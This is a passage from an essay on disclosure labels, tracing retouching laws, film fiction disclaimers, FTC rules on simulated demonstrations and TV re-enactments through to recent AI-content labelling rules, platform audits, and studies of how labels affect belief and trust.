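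Readers can easily miss a credit that discloses retouching, but an unaltered copy of the photograph can reveal the change. In June 1994 *Time* put a police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murder, on its cover after an artist had made it much darker. The contents page credited the picture as a photo-illustration, but most people who saw the cover never read that page. *Newsweek* printed the same photograph unaltered that week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare the two covers. This led to a public row over whether *Time* had made a black suspect look more sinister.

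Fashion advertising has no equivalent of the *Newsweek* cover. Several photographers often cover the same news event, so a rival with its own picture can expose a change. A brand commissions its own photographs and has no reason to publish the originals. Its competitors are also unlikely to complain, because many of them retouch their own photographs. With payola, by contrast, songwriters who did not bribe disc jockeys knew they were losing airtime.

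Fred Ritchin, a writer on photography and former picture editor of *The New York Times Magazine*, proposed a more consistent label in the 1990s. He wanted publications to print a small symbol beside any photograph they had digitally altered. If enough of them had used it, readers could have taken its absence as a sign that a photograph was unaltered. Publications did not adopt it. A publisher that used the symbol would have drawn attention to its own alterations while less scrupulous rivals printed theirs unmarked, and outsiders could not have told which unmarked photographs had been altered. The proposal also needed a threshold for what counted as alteration, since printers and picture editors had always lightened, darkened and cropped photographs.

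### The case for a symbolic law

Supporters of these laws can reasonably argue that a label may change which pictures people make even if almost nobody applies it. Rachel Adato, who sponsored the Israeli law, told a Knesset committee that the law's value lay in the public discussion and in committing modelling agencies to a norm. The Norwegian authority similarly told Kom24 that its rule has a preventive effect, and one aim of its guideline is to reduce the number of retouched bodies in advertising.

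The best evidence for this view is a ban on photographs of retouched models by Getty Images, one of the largest picture libraries, described in Dazed's *Norway now requires influencers to declare retouched photos on Instagram*. The ban took effect on the same day as the French decree, 1 October 2017, and covered pictures that made models look thinner or larger, the same changes that require a label under the decree. A library with French customers had a practical reason to act, since buyers of a retouched picture would have to label it and might not know that. Getty could also apply one rule to contributors everywhere, which the French government could not.

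A photo library can enforce such a rule more easily than a ministry because photographers have contracts with it and want to keep selling. The library still relies largely on their honesty, and a brand can buy an untouched picture and edit the model to look thinner afterwards. Getty's decision probably affected the pictures on sale more than the ones readers saw.

Some evidence from Israel supports this too. The Israeli Association of Eating Disorders told Gutreich that citizens and its own members sometimes warn city councils about posters of extremely thin models, and that the councils then remove the posters. The complaints are about thinness, which anyone can see, and the law gives them authority even though it has no penalties.

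But the norm has weakened where researchers can track it over time. The head of Yuli, a large Israeli modelling agency, said that fashion firms and advertising offices had to present medical certificates when the law was new. By January 2017, four years after it took effect, almost nobody asked for one. A certificate is easier to verify than an unedited photograph, so honest labelling probably did not last longer.

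Hildesheimer (2023) returned to the subject after ten years in *שקר החן והבל הפוטושופ* and judged that the law had failed by its results. She argued that it mainly restricts the models, who must undergo weight checks or lose work, while the industry may go on profiting from images of extreme thinness. Users' opinions may also have shifted. Several teenagers at a Norwegian workshop in 2020 favoured labels on retouched pictures, according to *Reklame i sosiale medier*, a report by Norway's media authority, Medietilsynet. After the rule took effect, Kom24 reported on a survey in which both young people and marketers were sceptical of the label, for different reasons.

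## Notices that protect the publisher: dramatization and fiction disclaimers

Advertisers rarely label retouched photographs, even where a law requires it. For about ninety years, film studios have ended nearly every film with a notice that its characters are fictitious, although no law requires one. They want protection from libel suits, so they have kept using the notice long after it stopped informing audiences.

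### The Rasputin case

In 1932 Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) released *Rasputin and the Empress*, about the mystic who gained influence over the last Russian tsar's family. Prince Felix Yusupov had killed Rasputin in 1916 and written a memoir about it. In the film, the killer is a Prince Chegodieff, and Rasputin hypnotises and rapes the prince's wife, Natasha. Yusupov had little ground to object to being shown as a killer, but his wife Irina, a niece of the tsar, had never met Rasputin. According to Slate's *The Strange Reason Nearly Every Film Ends by Saying It’s Fiction* (2016), an MGM researcher warned the studio that the couple might sue, and the studio fired her.

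Irina sued for libel in England, and MGM replied that Natasha was purely fictional. *When a Russian Princess Sued MGM* (Korn, 2025) describes letters in which the studio's lawyer asked the State Department for American diplomats who had been in Russia in 1916, hoping they would testify for MGM. The department refused. In March 1934 the jury awarded Irina £25,000, then about $125,000.

MGM had damaged its own defence by telling audiences, on a card at the start of the film, that a few of the characters were still alive and the rest had died violently. This pointed viewers to the Yusupovs. *Rasputin Film Appeal*, a 1934 newspaper report on Papers Past, quotes Lord Justice Scrutton as saying on appeal that MGM's own description of the film had led the jury to identify Natasha with the princess. MGM's barrister told the court that the princess had threatened 250 more lawsuits against theatres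 outside London. At £1,000 each, those would have cost ten times the original award.

MGM lost the appeal and settled the remaining suits that August. Papers Past's *Record Damages Paid* gives one estimate of more than £100,000 for the settlement and another of £55,000, including the jury's award. MGM also agreed to publish a statement that Natasha was a purely fictional character.

Other studios began to put fiction notices on their films. Slate reports that a judge had told MGM it might have done better with a notice that the film did not portray real people. The newspaper report of the appeal judgment contains no such advice, but the size of the award was probably enough to warn the studios. The notice that spread was much broader than the statement MGM had agreed to publish, which concerned one character in one film. The standard notice covers every name, character and incident, and describes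 any resemblance to real people as coincidental.

Studios soon attached the notice to films it plainly did not fit. The credits of *Raging Bull* (1980) list the boxer Jake LaMotta as a consultant and his memoir as a source, and minutes later state that the story is fictional. The screenwriter John August defended the notice on *Elephant*, a film inspired by the Columbine school shootings, but called the wording "pretty much boilerplate". He said it appears in the credits of most films, between a notice about the treatment of animals and a union logo.

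### What the notice is worth in court

The standard wording fits cases where the resemblance is accidental. In 1910 a British newspaper lost a libel case to a man named Artemus Jones after printing a story about an invented character of that name. The case meant that a publisher could be liable to someone it had never heard of. August's example of such a person is a man named Hannibal Lector in Boise, Idaho, who objects to being mistaken for the fictional cannibal.

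A disclaimer protects the publisher much less when the writer had a real person in mind. American courts ask whether a reasonable viewer would recognise the person and take the scene as a statement of fact, and the disclaimer is only part of what that viewer sees. The table compares the Rasputin case with four American suits against Netflix.

| Work | What suggested that it was factual | Fiction notice | Outcome |
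|---|---|---|---|
| *Rasputin and the Empress* (1932) | Opening card about surviving characters | None | Jury awarded £25,000 |
| *The Laundromat* (2019) | Opening card, "Based on actual secrets" | At the end | Judge found that no reasonable viewer would take the film as objective fact |
| *The Queen's Gambit* (2020) | A real player's name and career | Yes | Judge let the defamation claim go ahead |
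| *When They See Us* (2019) | A real criminal case, with real names | In the end credits | Judge ordered a trial, and the parties settled |
| *Baby Reindeer* (2024) | Opening card, "This is a true story" | At the end of each episode | Judge let the defamation claim go ahead |

The chess drama *The Queen's Gambit* has an invented heroine, but in the last episode a commentator mentions Nona Gaprindashvili, a real champion, and says that she "has never faced men". According to her complaint against Netflix, she had played at least 59 men by 1968, the year of the scene, including ten grandmasters. The novel on which the series is based says that she had often played the Russian grandmasters. Netflix argued that nobody would take a line in a fictional series as fact.

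The judge disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2022) treats the fiction notice as a factor in the analysis, "albeit not a dispositive one". It contrasts the line about Gaprindashvili with the plot of *The Laundromat*, a film about a law firm whose clients laundered money. Viewers would know that the film had dramatised its story, but the line resembled the true details that writers add to make a story believable. The notice, which covered the whole series, therefore gave little protection to its most factual-looking line.

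*Baby Reindeer* ended each episode with a notice that contradicted its opening card. Fiona Harvey says she is the model for Martha, a stalker who goes to prison in the series, but Harvey reportedly has no conviction for stalking. According to MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court found that the opening card outweighed the notice. Mondaq's *Netflix's Baby Reindeer Prances Its Way Into Court on Defamation Claims* quotes the judge's view that the card invited the audience to accept the series as fact. The earlier stage play used the more cautious "based on a true story", as The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* points out.

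Patton (2026), in *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*, reports that Harvey, who is seeking more than $150 million, filed a longer complaint in November 2026 after an appeal by Netflix had delayed the case for a year. C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case* reports that the jury trial is set for May 2027.

Netflix had the same incentives in 2024 that MGM had in 1932. A claim to truth at the beginning attracts viewers, and a fiction notice there would undercut that claim, so producers put the notice at the end, where it does them no harm and few people see it.

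### Simulated demonstrations in advertising

American advertisers learned to use dramatization notices from a regulator. The leading case concerned Rapid Shave, a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream. In three one-minute television commercials, an announcer claimed that the cream could soften even sandpaper, and a razor then shaved the surface clean in one stroke. The surface was really plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking before it could be shaved, and on the television of the time it would have looked like plain coloured paper.

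The Federal Trade Commission found deception about both the speed of the cream and the hidden prop, but only the second finding reached the Supreme Court. Colgate and its advertising agency argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how a commercial shows it working. Warren (1965), writing for the Court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, ruled against them. He accepted the FTC's finding that they had told viewers that the cream could shave sandpaper, that someone had proved this by experiment, and that the viewers were now watching that experiment. The last claim was false even if the other two were true. Warren compared it to an invented testimonial, because both give buyers a false reason to rely on something other than the seller's word.

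The FTC's first order was much broader and seemed to forbid every undisclosed prop. Its lawyer told the appeal court that a celebrity who praised an iced tea while drinking something else would be deceiving the public. After the court objected, the FTC confined its order to tests, experiments and demonstrations offered as proof. Under this narrower order, which the Supreme Court upheld, an advertiser may film happy actors eating mashed potato in place of ice cream without a notice. But if the commercial invites viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture from the picture, the advertiser has to disclose the potato because it is false evidence.

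This limit kept the label useful. Studio lights melt ice cream, so props are common in food advertising, and viewers would have learned little from a notice on each one that helped them decide whether to buy the product. When a fake demonstration carries a notice, viewers know to disregard the evidence they have just seen. The companies complained that informing viewers would be impractical. Warren thought the "ingenious advertising world" could manage it, and added that if it could not, such commercials did not have to continue.

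Advertisers disclosed simulations with a few words at the bottom of the screen, such as "simulated" or "dramatization". Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an advertisement that presents someone as an actual customer should likewise use one or clearly disclose that the person is not a customer, which is a common reason for the line "actor portrayal". Neither rule calls for a notice on an ordinary scene that nobody would mistake for proof or testimony, but a cautious advertiser may add one anyway.

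The notice does not excuse a false claim about the product. If Colgate had put "simulated" under its plexiglass, viewers would still have believed that the cream worked on sandpaper in seconds.

### Re-enactments in television news

Viewers expect news pictures to be real, so omitting a notice from a news report can mislead them more than omitting one from a commercial. In July 1989 ABC's *World News Tonight* reported that Felix Bloch, an American diplomat under investigation for espionage, had handed a briefcase to a Soviet agent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Journalism and Fakery Don’t Mix* (1989), the programme illustrated this with two grainy photographs that actors had posed for, with no label on the screen. ABC later called the missing label a "terrible mistake".

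Roone Arledge, the head of ABC News, said the producers had wanted an artist's sketch of the exchange but had no artist available (Los Angeles Times, 1989). They took a Polaroid of a staged exchange and planned to turn it into a sketch electronically, but the control room did not know this and aired the photograph unaltered. The photograph needed a label because viewers could mistake it for the real exchange, which would not have happened with a sketch.

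News executives disagreed about whether labelling re-enactments was enough. Networks were losing viewers to cable channels, and re-enactments were one way to make news programmes more dramatic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Image Versus Reality in TV News* (1989) quotes Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News, who feared "a very dangerous pattern" even where a particular re-enactment was justified. NBC News decided in November 1989 to stop using re-enactments. In its code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, takes the milder position that journalists should label them clearly.

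A newsroom has good reason to apply the "re-enactment" label accurately. If it labeled all its footage that way, viewers would stop believing its real footage, which is what it sells. A film studio loses almost nothing by telling audiences that a true story is invented, if the notice appears in the last minute of the credits.

### Whether viewers read and use the notices

Judges have had to guess what viewers understand. In the case over *When They See Us*, a drama about five teenagers wrongly convicted of attacking a jogger in Central Park, the court thought an average viewer would know the dialogue was not a word-for-word record. But it would not assume that the viewer would take the series as "more fiction than fact", according to Steptoe's *Docudrama Over Central Park Five Can Be the Subject of Defamation Claims*.

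Puck's *The Ava DuVernay/Netflix Suit No One Talks About* (2023) remarks that Netflix viewers frequently skip the credits, where the series had its notice. A notice may not help much even when people read it. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films, some of which contradicted the texts. A week later, many students recalled the films' errors and attributed them to the texts. A general warning that such films can be inaccurate did not prevent this, but a warning that identified the particular error greatly reduced it.

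The students knew they were in a study and watched short clips with the relevant text to hand, so they probably had a better chance of correcting the errors than people watching at home. The standard fiction notice is also vaguer than the general warning and comes after the film. Even a specific warning may leave some of the false impression in place, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with deepfakes.

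British politicians and actors raised the same worry about *The Crown*, Netflix's drama about the royal family. In 2020 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, asked for a fiction notice at the start of episodes. Netflix saw no need for one, replying that its members already understood the series was a drama. In October 2022, after the actress Judi Dench made a similar request, Netflix described the series as a "fictional dramatisation" in the text accompanying a trailer. Puck reports that a judge later described the notice as appearing at the beginning of each episode, which goes further than the 2022 press accounts.

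That judge was hearing the suit over *When They See Us*, and Netflix's treatment of *The Crown* counted against the company. If Netflix could warn viewers at the start of one series, the plaintiff could ask why it had not done so for the one that portrayed her. Once a publisher voluntarily puts a notice on one production, it can be hard to leave it off the next.

### Why publishers label everything

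Adding the notice costs a studio little and may reduce a small risk of a very large loss. If an extra line in the credits costs $100 and losing a libel suit would cost $10 million, the notice is worth adding as long as it lowers the chance of losing by more than one in 100,000. It could do that even if courts nearly always ignored it. Nobody fines a studio for calling a true story fictional, so the studio has no similar financial reason to leave the notice off *Raging Bull*.

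When every studio reasons like this, coverage is 100% because every invented film carries the notice, and the error rate is also 100% because every film about real people carries it too. Suppose that, of 1,000 films, 700 are wholly invented and 300 portray real people. If all of them carry the notice, a film with the notice has a 70% chance of being wholly invented, which is what a viewer would have guessed without it, so the label provides no information. If studios left it off the 300 films about real people, it would provide 0.88 bits per film, the most that any label could provide here. If they left it off only 30 of the 300, the chance that a labelled film was wholly invented would rise only to about 72%.

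Studios have put fiction disclaimers on their films almost without exception since the 1930s, although no rule requires them and few viewers notice them or could learn anything from them. A publisher could likewise put a blanket AI notice on everything to protect itself, even if readers learn little from it.

Some studios have made the wording more accurate. Slate notes that recent notices may acknowledge that real events inspired part of a film. The one on *When They See Us* does so, and adds that the makers have fictionalised certain characters, incidents and dialogue. The notice is true but does not identify which ones are invented. If the writers invented ten of a drama's 40 scenes, a viewer who knows that proportion and has read the notice should still give each scene a 25% chance of being invented. Captions on the ten invented scenes would identify them.

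Producers have legal as well as stylistic reasons to avoid captioning individual scenes. Captioning ten of 40 scenes implies that the other 30 are accurate, which makes an error in one of those harder to defend. A vague notice implies nothing about the accuracy of any particular scene. Lawyers who want to reduce the risk of a suit therefore need a different notice from viewers who want to know what happened.

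Specific notices appear when someone other than the publisher can demand them. The FTC could require Colgate to disclose a fake demonstration, and Irina Yusupov could make MGM publish a statement about Natasha because she had won in court. Linda Fairstein, the former prosecutor who sued over *When They See Us*, had less leverage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix, Ava DuVernay settle defamation lawsuit* (2024), director Ava DuVernay said Fairstein had originally demanded money and a notice that everything about her in the series was fabricated. DuVernay and Netflix refused. Days before trial, the parties agreed that Netflix would donate $1 million to a charity for wrongly convicted people and move its existing notice from the end credits to the beginning. Viewers are now more likely to see the notice, but it still does not mention Fairstein.

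## How AI labels have fared so far

Film studios have used fiction notices for ninety years. Most AI labelling rules are less than three years old, but legislators, judges and companies have already changed many of them.

### Changes to the rules

The table lists rules and proposals that governments or courts altered between 2024 and 2026.

| Rule or proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| A US appeals court's proposed certificate for filings written with AI (2023) | The court dropped it in June 2024 |
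| The FCC's proposed on-air notice for political advertisements with AI content (2024) | The FCC had not adopted it when its leadership changed in January 2025 |
| California's two laws on election deepfakes (2024) | A federal judge struck them down in August 2025 |
| Utah's chatbot notice (2024) | The legislature narrowed it in 2025 and extended its life to July 2027 |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | The legislature delayed its start by seven months and added duties for platforms and camera makers |
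| India's label for synthetic media (draft of 2025) | The government dropped a requirement that the label cover 10% of the picture, then brought in the rest |
| The EU's machine-readable mark (2024) | Legislators gave older generators four more months |

Utah was the first American state to pass a law specifically about generative AI, and it narrowed the law within about a year. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), the original act required people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of AI at the start of any dealing with a consumer. These occupations include accountants, psychologists and nurses (Future of Privacy Forum, *Chatbots in Check*). Since May 2025, people in these occupations have had to give an opening notice only for "high-risk" interactions, in which the system collects sensitive data and gives advice that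 someone might rely on for an important decision. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the act and the amendments, said the first version covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do much harm.

In other dealings, the amended text published by the Utah Legislature requires a business to disclose only if the consumer makes "a clear and unambiguous request". People who don't suspect they are talking to a machine won't ask, though they would learn the most from a notice.

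The amendments also protect any business that discloses clearly at the start of a conversation and throughout it. Because fines are $2,500 per violation and it is unclear what counts as "high-risk", a cautious firm may put the notice on every chat. Studios add fiction notices to every film for similar reasons, although the chatbot notice would always be true.

Utah's act was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it when they narrowed it. In the same session they passed rules for mental health chatbots, including a requirement to disclose any advertising in the conversation. According to the website Ungovr, legislators added provenance standards for large AI providers in the 2026 session, while a bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but died in the Senate.

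The EU delayed its labelling duties much less than other parts of the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties on many high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because technical standards were not ready. The Commission had proposed giving older AI generators until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but legislators shortened this to December 2026. Firms still had little time to prepare, because the Commission published its final labelling code on 10 June and the main duties applied on 2 August. The amendment was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July.

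In the United States, rules on election deepfakes conflict with the constitutional protection of political speech. California passed two such laws. One restricted deceptive election material and allowed satire only with a label, and the other required large platforms to remove or label some of this material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. In a preliminary ruling in October 2024, Judge John Mendez noted that the prescribed label would have filled the screen of a video like Kohls's. In August 2025 he found that the first law violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post.

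The FCC proposed a milder rule that would have required radio and television stations to ask whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce it on air. The commission voted three to two in July 2024 to seek comments on it. Brendan Carr, who voted against it, became chairman the following January.

After lawyers elsewhere submitted briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the output. Most of the comments it received were opposed, and lawyers persuaded the court to drop the proposal. Lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, so judges could punish invented citations without a certificate. The EU's exemption for text with a responsible editor rests on similar reasoning.

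President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 threatened state labelling laws in general. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the law on synthetic performers in advertising the same day as the order, and Utah passed four AI laws in 2026.

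### How often platforms apply the labels

*Indicator*'s first audit, in 2025, found correct labels on a third of test posts, partly because TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often missed the output of their own generators. By March 2026, *Indicator* found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The best platforms correctly labelled up to 67% of test posts, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third.

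Whether platforms labelled AI content correctly depended on whether the generator and the platform used the same kind of mark. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news pictures, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise pictures from Meta AI that Instagram did recognise. Meta writes the AI origin into a field of the file's ordinary photo metadata. Many other firms use Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Meta.

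Some platforms read the marks without showing users anything. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only for internal purposes.

An audit that uses marked files from well-known generators is an easy test. Someone who wants to deceive can try to avoid a label by taking a screenshot, which discards the metadata, or by using a generator that adds none. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, instead examined synthetic images in search results. About half of those on TikTok had a label, but the uploader's own disclosure was often hidden in a long list of hashtags. On Instagram, it found only 13 posts with such images, and three of them had a label.

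AI labels can fail to appear even after people complain. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook video of ruined buildings, presented as live from Haifa, received more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that AI had made it, and six users reported it. Meta's automated systems did not send the reports to a human reviewer, and fact-checkers never got to the video in their queue.

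In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains why Meta's system could not label an AI-generated video. Meta could automatically label only still images, so it relied on uploaders to disclose AI use in video and sound. Its stronger "High Risk" label required a decision by an in-house team, which looked at the video only after the Board had taken the case. The team thought too much time had passed by then for a label to matter. The Board disagreed and overturned the decision to leave the video up without a label. It recommended better detection tools and much wider use of the stronger labels.

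Platforms have gone further with advertisements. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, Meta began scanning all advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in June 2026 and labelling those with AI-made images or video, and advertisers cannot opt out. In July, Google added a panel explaining how an advertisement was made. Platforms can press advertisers harder than ordinary users, because rejecting an advertisement loses them only that sale. But according to Meta's help pages, the label is on a screen behind a three-dot menu and only sometimes beside the word "Sponsored", so few people who scroll past will see it.

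According to the same article, TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos through its detection systems. Working out what share of AI-made videos this covers would also require knowing how many were uploaded.

### Scientific papers and newspapers

Labelling is much rarer for text. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied 5,114 academic journals and found that 70% had adopted policies on AI, mostly requiring authors to disclose its use. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. They also examined the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use. Even if only one in ten of those papers had used AI, only about 1% of those that used it would have disclosed it.

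Some authors who didn't disclose AI use broke no rule, since some journals had no policy and others exempt help with grammar. The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes several journals, gives a better comparison because it requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. It ran AI-detection software on its submissions and found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Authors had disclosed AI use for fewer than a quarter of those papers. Detectors make mistakes, but far too few to explain a gap that large.

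Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran the same detector, Pangram, on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure in five. At that rate, an article without a notice still has an 8.6% chance of containing AI text, compared with 9% for all articles.

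American newspapers have no general duty to disclose AI use, so most of these articles broke no law. Scientists have an explicit duty to disclose it but probably have little fear of being caught, since a journal that suspects AI use has only the detector's estimate as evidence. The retouching laws have the same problem.

### Meta and Steam redraw the line

In May 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts whose files carried an industry-standard AI mark. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera, including a photograph of a basketball game by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Editing software could add the mark when a photographer used an AI tool for a small correction, such as removing a speck.

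In July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info", which covers both generated and edited images. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that, according to Meta, the labels had not always matched what people expected. That September Meta moved the label for edited images into the post's menu and kept it in view only for images it believed AI had generated. Meta's own account is in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

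The new wording avoids false accusations by being less specific. Suppose 100 pictures carry the mark, and AI generated 30 of them and touched up the other 70. "Made with AI" would mislead viewers about the 70. "AI info" would be accurate on all 100, but viewers would need the label's position or an extra tap to find the 30. Meta had the same reason to prefer a vague notice as the film studios that wrote "edited for content", because people complain when a label overstates what was done to their work.

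Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, changed which uses of AI its label covers. Since January 2024, developers have had to disclose generative AI on a form called the *Content Survey*, and Steam shows the disclosure on the game's page. The survey originally covered any content made with the help of AI tools during development, such as art, code and sound.

Tim Sweeney heads Epic Games, which runs a rival shop to Steam. In late 2025 he argued that shops should drop AI labels because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. In January 2026 Valve kept Steam's label but rewrote the form. Developers now have to disclose AI content only if it "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", or appears in marketing. They no longer have to disclose coding assistants and other tools for working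 faster. The rule still covers artwork, audio, translation and story, according to 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI*.

Sweeney was largely right about code, and Valve's new form addresses that objection. Programmers use AI so widely that a label covering code would soon appear on almost every game. Even under the narrower rule, labels have spread quickly. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) describes a community analysis in which the share of new games with a disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. The table uses yearly figures from GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*. The last column gives the entropy, which is the most information a label could provide if every developer disclosed honestly.

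| Year of release | Games with a disclosure | Share of games checked | Most information per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 1.3% | 0.10 bits |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 11.2% | 0.51 bits |
| 2025 | 3,891 | 20.1% | 0.72 bits |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 12,611 | 41.0% | 0.98 bits |

On these figures, Steam's label is close to its most informative. A buyer can no longer reliably guess whether a new game contains AI-made art, so the label provides nearly a full bit of information. If the share of new games with AI-made art keeps rising past half, the label will become less informative again, and developers who use no AI will have more reason to advertise that.

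Not all developers disclose AI use honestly, and Valve can't easily check. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, reports that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to disclose AI use. Successful studios may use less AI, or they may have more to lose by admitting it. Chen also reports that games with the label average fewer positive reviews. The label may not be the cause, because small studios account for most of the increase in disclosures, and their games tend to have fewer players and therefore fewer reviews of any kind.

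In June 2026, Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney called Steam's AI disclosure a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). But in a March 2026 survey by GamesIndustry.biz, cited by Chen, 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, and nearly half objected to Valve's new threshold. Artists, writers and voice actors have an interest in a label that sets their work apart from a machine's.

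### Belief, persuasion and trust

An AI label may not make a message less persuasive, even to users who see the label and believe it. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a label did not significantly weaken a message's persuasive effect, and the result was the same for supporters of different parties. The experiment covered four subjects, including geoengineering and the import of medicines. The researchers chose them because they were neither widely discussed nor highly polarising, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). The experiment therefore could not show whether people with firm opinions might use the label as an excuse to dismiss a message they disliked. The label also described the author as an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than any notice the law requires.

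News headlines fare worse when labelled. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines with and without the label "AI-generated". People rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they carried the label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as when a label called the headline false. Altay and Gilardi traced it to readers' assumption that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A newspaper that used AI only to shorten a headline would therefore be penalised for something it had not done, much like the photographers whose pictures Meta labelled.

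In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona also found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not mention it. Students' trust was 16% lower in a professor who admitted using AI for grading, and clients' trust was 20% lower in a graphic designer who admitted using it. Trust was still lower when the disclosure was worded more softly, for example with a note that a human had checked the work. People whom someone else exposed as AI users were trusted even less than those who admitted it.

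Whether a designer is better off admitting AI use therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that admitting it lowers trust in the designer by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. A designer who cares only about trust does better by admitting it if the chance of exposure is greater than 20/30, or two in three. At the current odds of exposure, most would stay silent. For disclosure to be the better choice, exposure would have to be much more likely or the penalty for honesty smaller. That penalty may shrink if people come to assume that everyone uses AI.

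### What a missing label suggests

Labels also affect what people believe about items that lack them. In experiments published in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. AI labels can have a similar effect, as in the experiment where they led people to believe more of the false claims that came with human-made images.

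In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (2026), Irfan, a researcher on deepfake detection, proposes that regulators measure a "false reassurance rate", or how often labels lead users to a wrong conclusion, for example that unlabelled content is genuine or that labelled content is harmless. He compares AI labels to the cookie notices on European websites, which many people accept out of habit without reading.

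A missing label should reassure viewers more on some platforms than on others. The table is based on the assumptions that 20% of the realistic images on each platform are AI-made and that platforms wrongly label 1% of the others. The coverage figures come from *Indicator*'s 2026 audit.

| Platform | Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
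| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% | 18% |

On Instagram, a user who sees no label should lower the estimated chance that a post is AI-generated only from 20% to 18%, which is too small a change to justify checking. These figures probably overstate how useful labels are, because the people most determined to deceive also avoid them.

People can also use the prevalence of fakes to dismiss real evidence, which lawyers and researchers call the liar's dividend. The Oversight Board reports that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, people passed off AI images as real and called real ones fake. Labels about an image's origin do not easily correct either kind of false claim. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated.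 A correct AI label on the video could have led viewers to doubt that the attack happened.

### "Human-made" marks and signed photographs

As AI content becomes common, some producers have begun to label work made without it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. An author registers a title, declares that a person wrote the text apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and signs a licence to use the logo. The Guild does not test the manuscript, but readers can look up the title in a public register, and the Guild can sue anyone who misuses its trademark. An author who lies therefore risks a lawsuit and public embarrassment, a stronger penalty than most AI labels carry, but someone would still have to prove that AI wrote the book.

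Other producers rely on their word alone. The makers of the 2024 film *Heretic* stated in the credits that they had used no generative AI. Polygon Treehouse, a small British game studio, offers other developers a free seal for games that contain no generative AI. iHeartMedia, the largest owner of American radio stations, began promoting its programmes as "guaranteed human" in late 2025. It promised not to use AI presenters or play music by synthetic singers presented as human, but it still uses AI for tasks such as scheduling and preparing shows. The promise does not cover whether a presenter is live or recorded.

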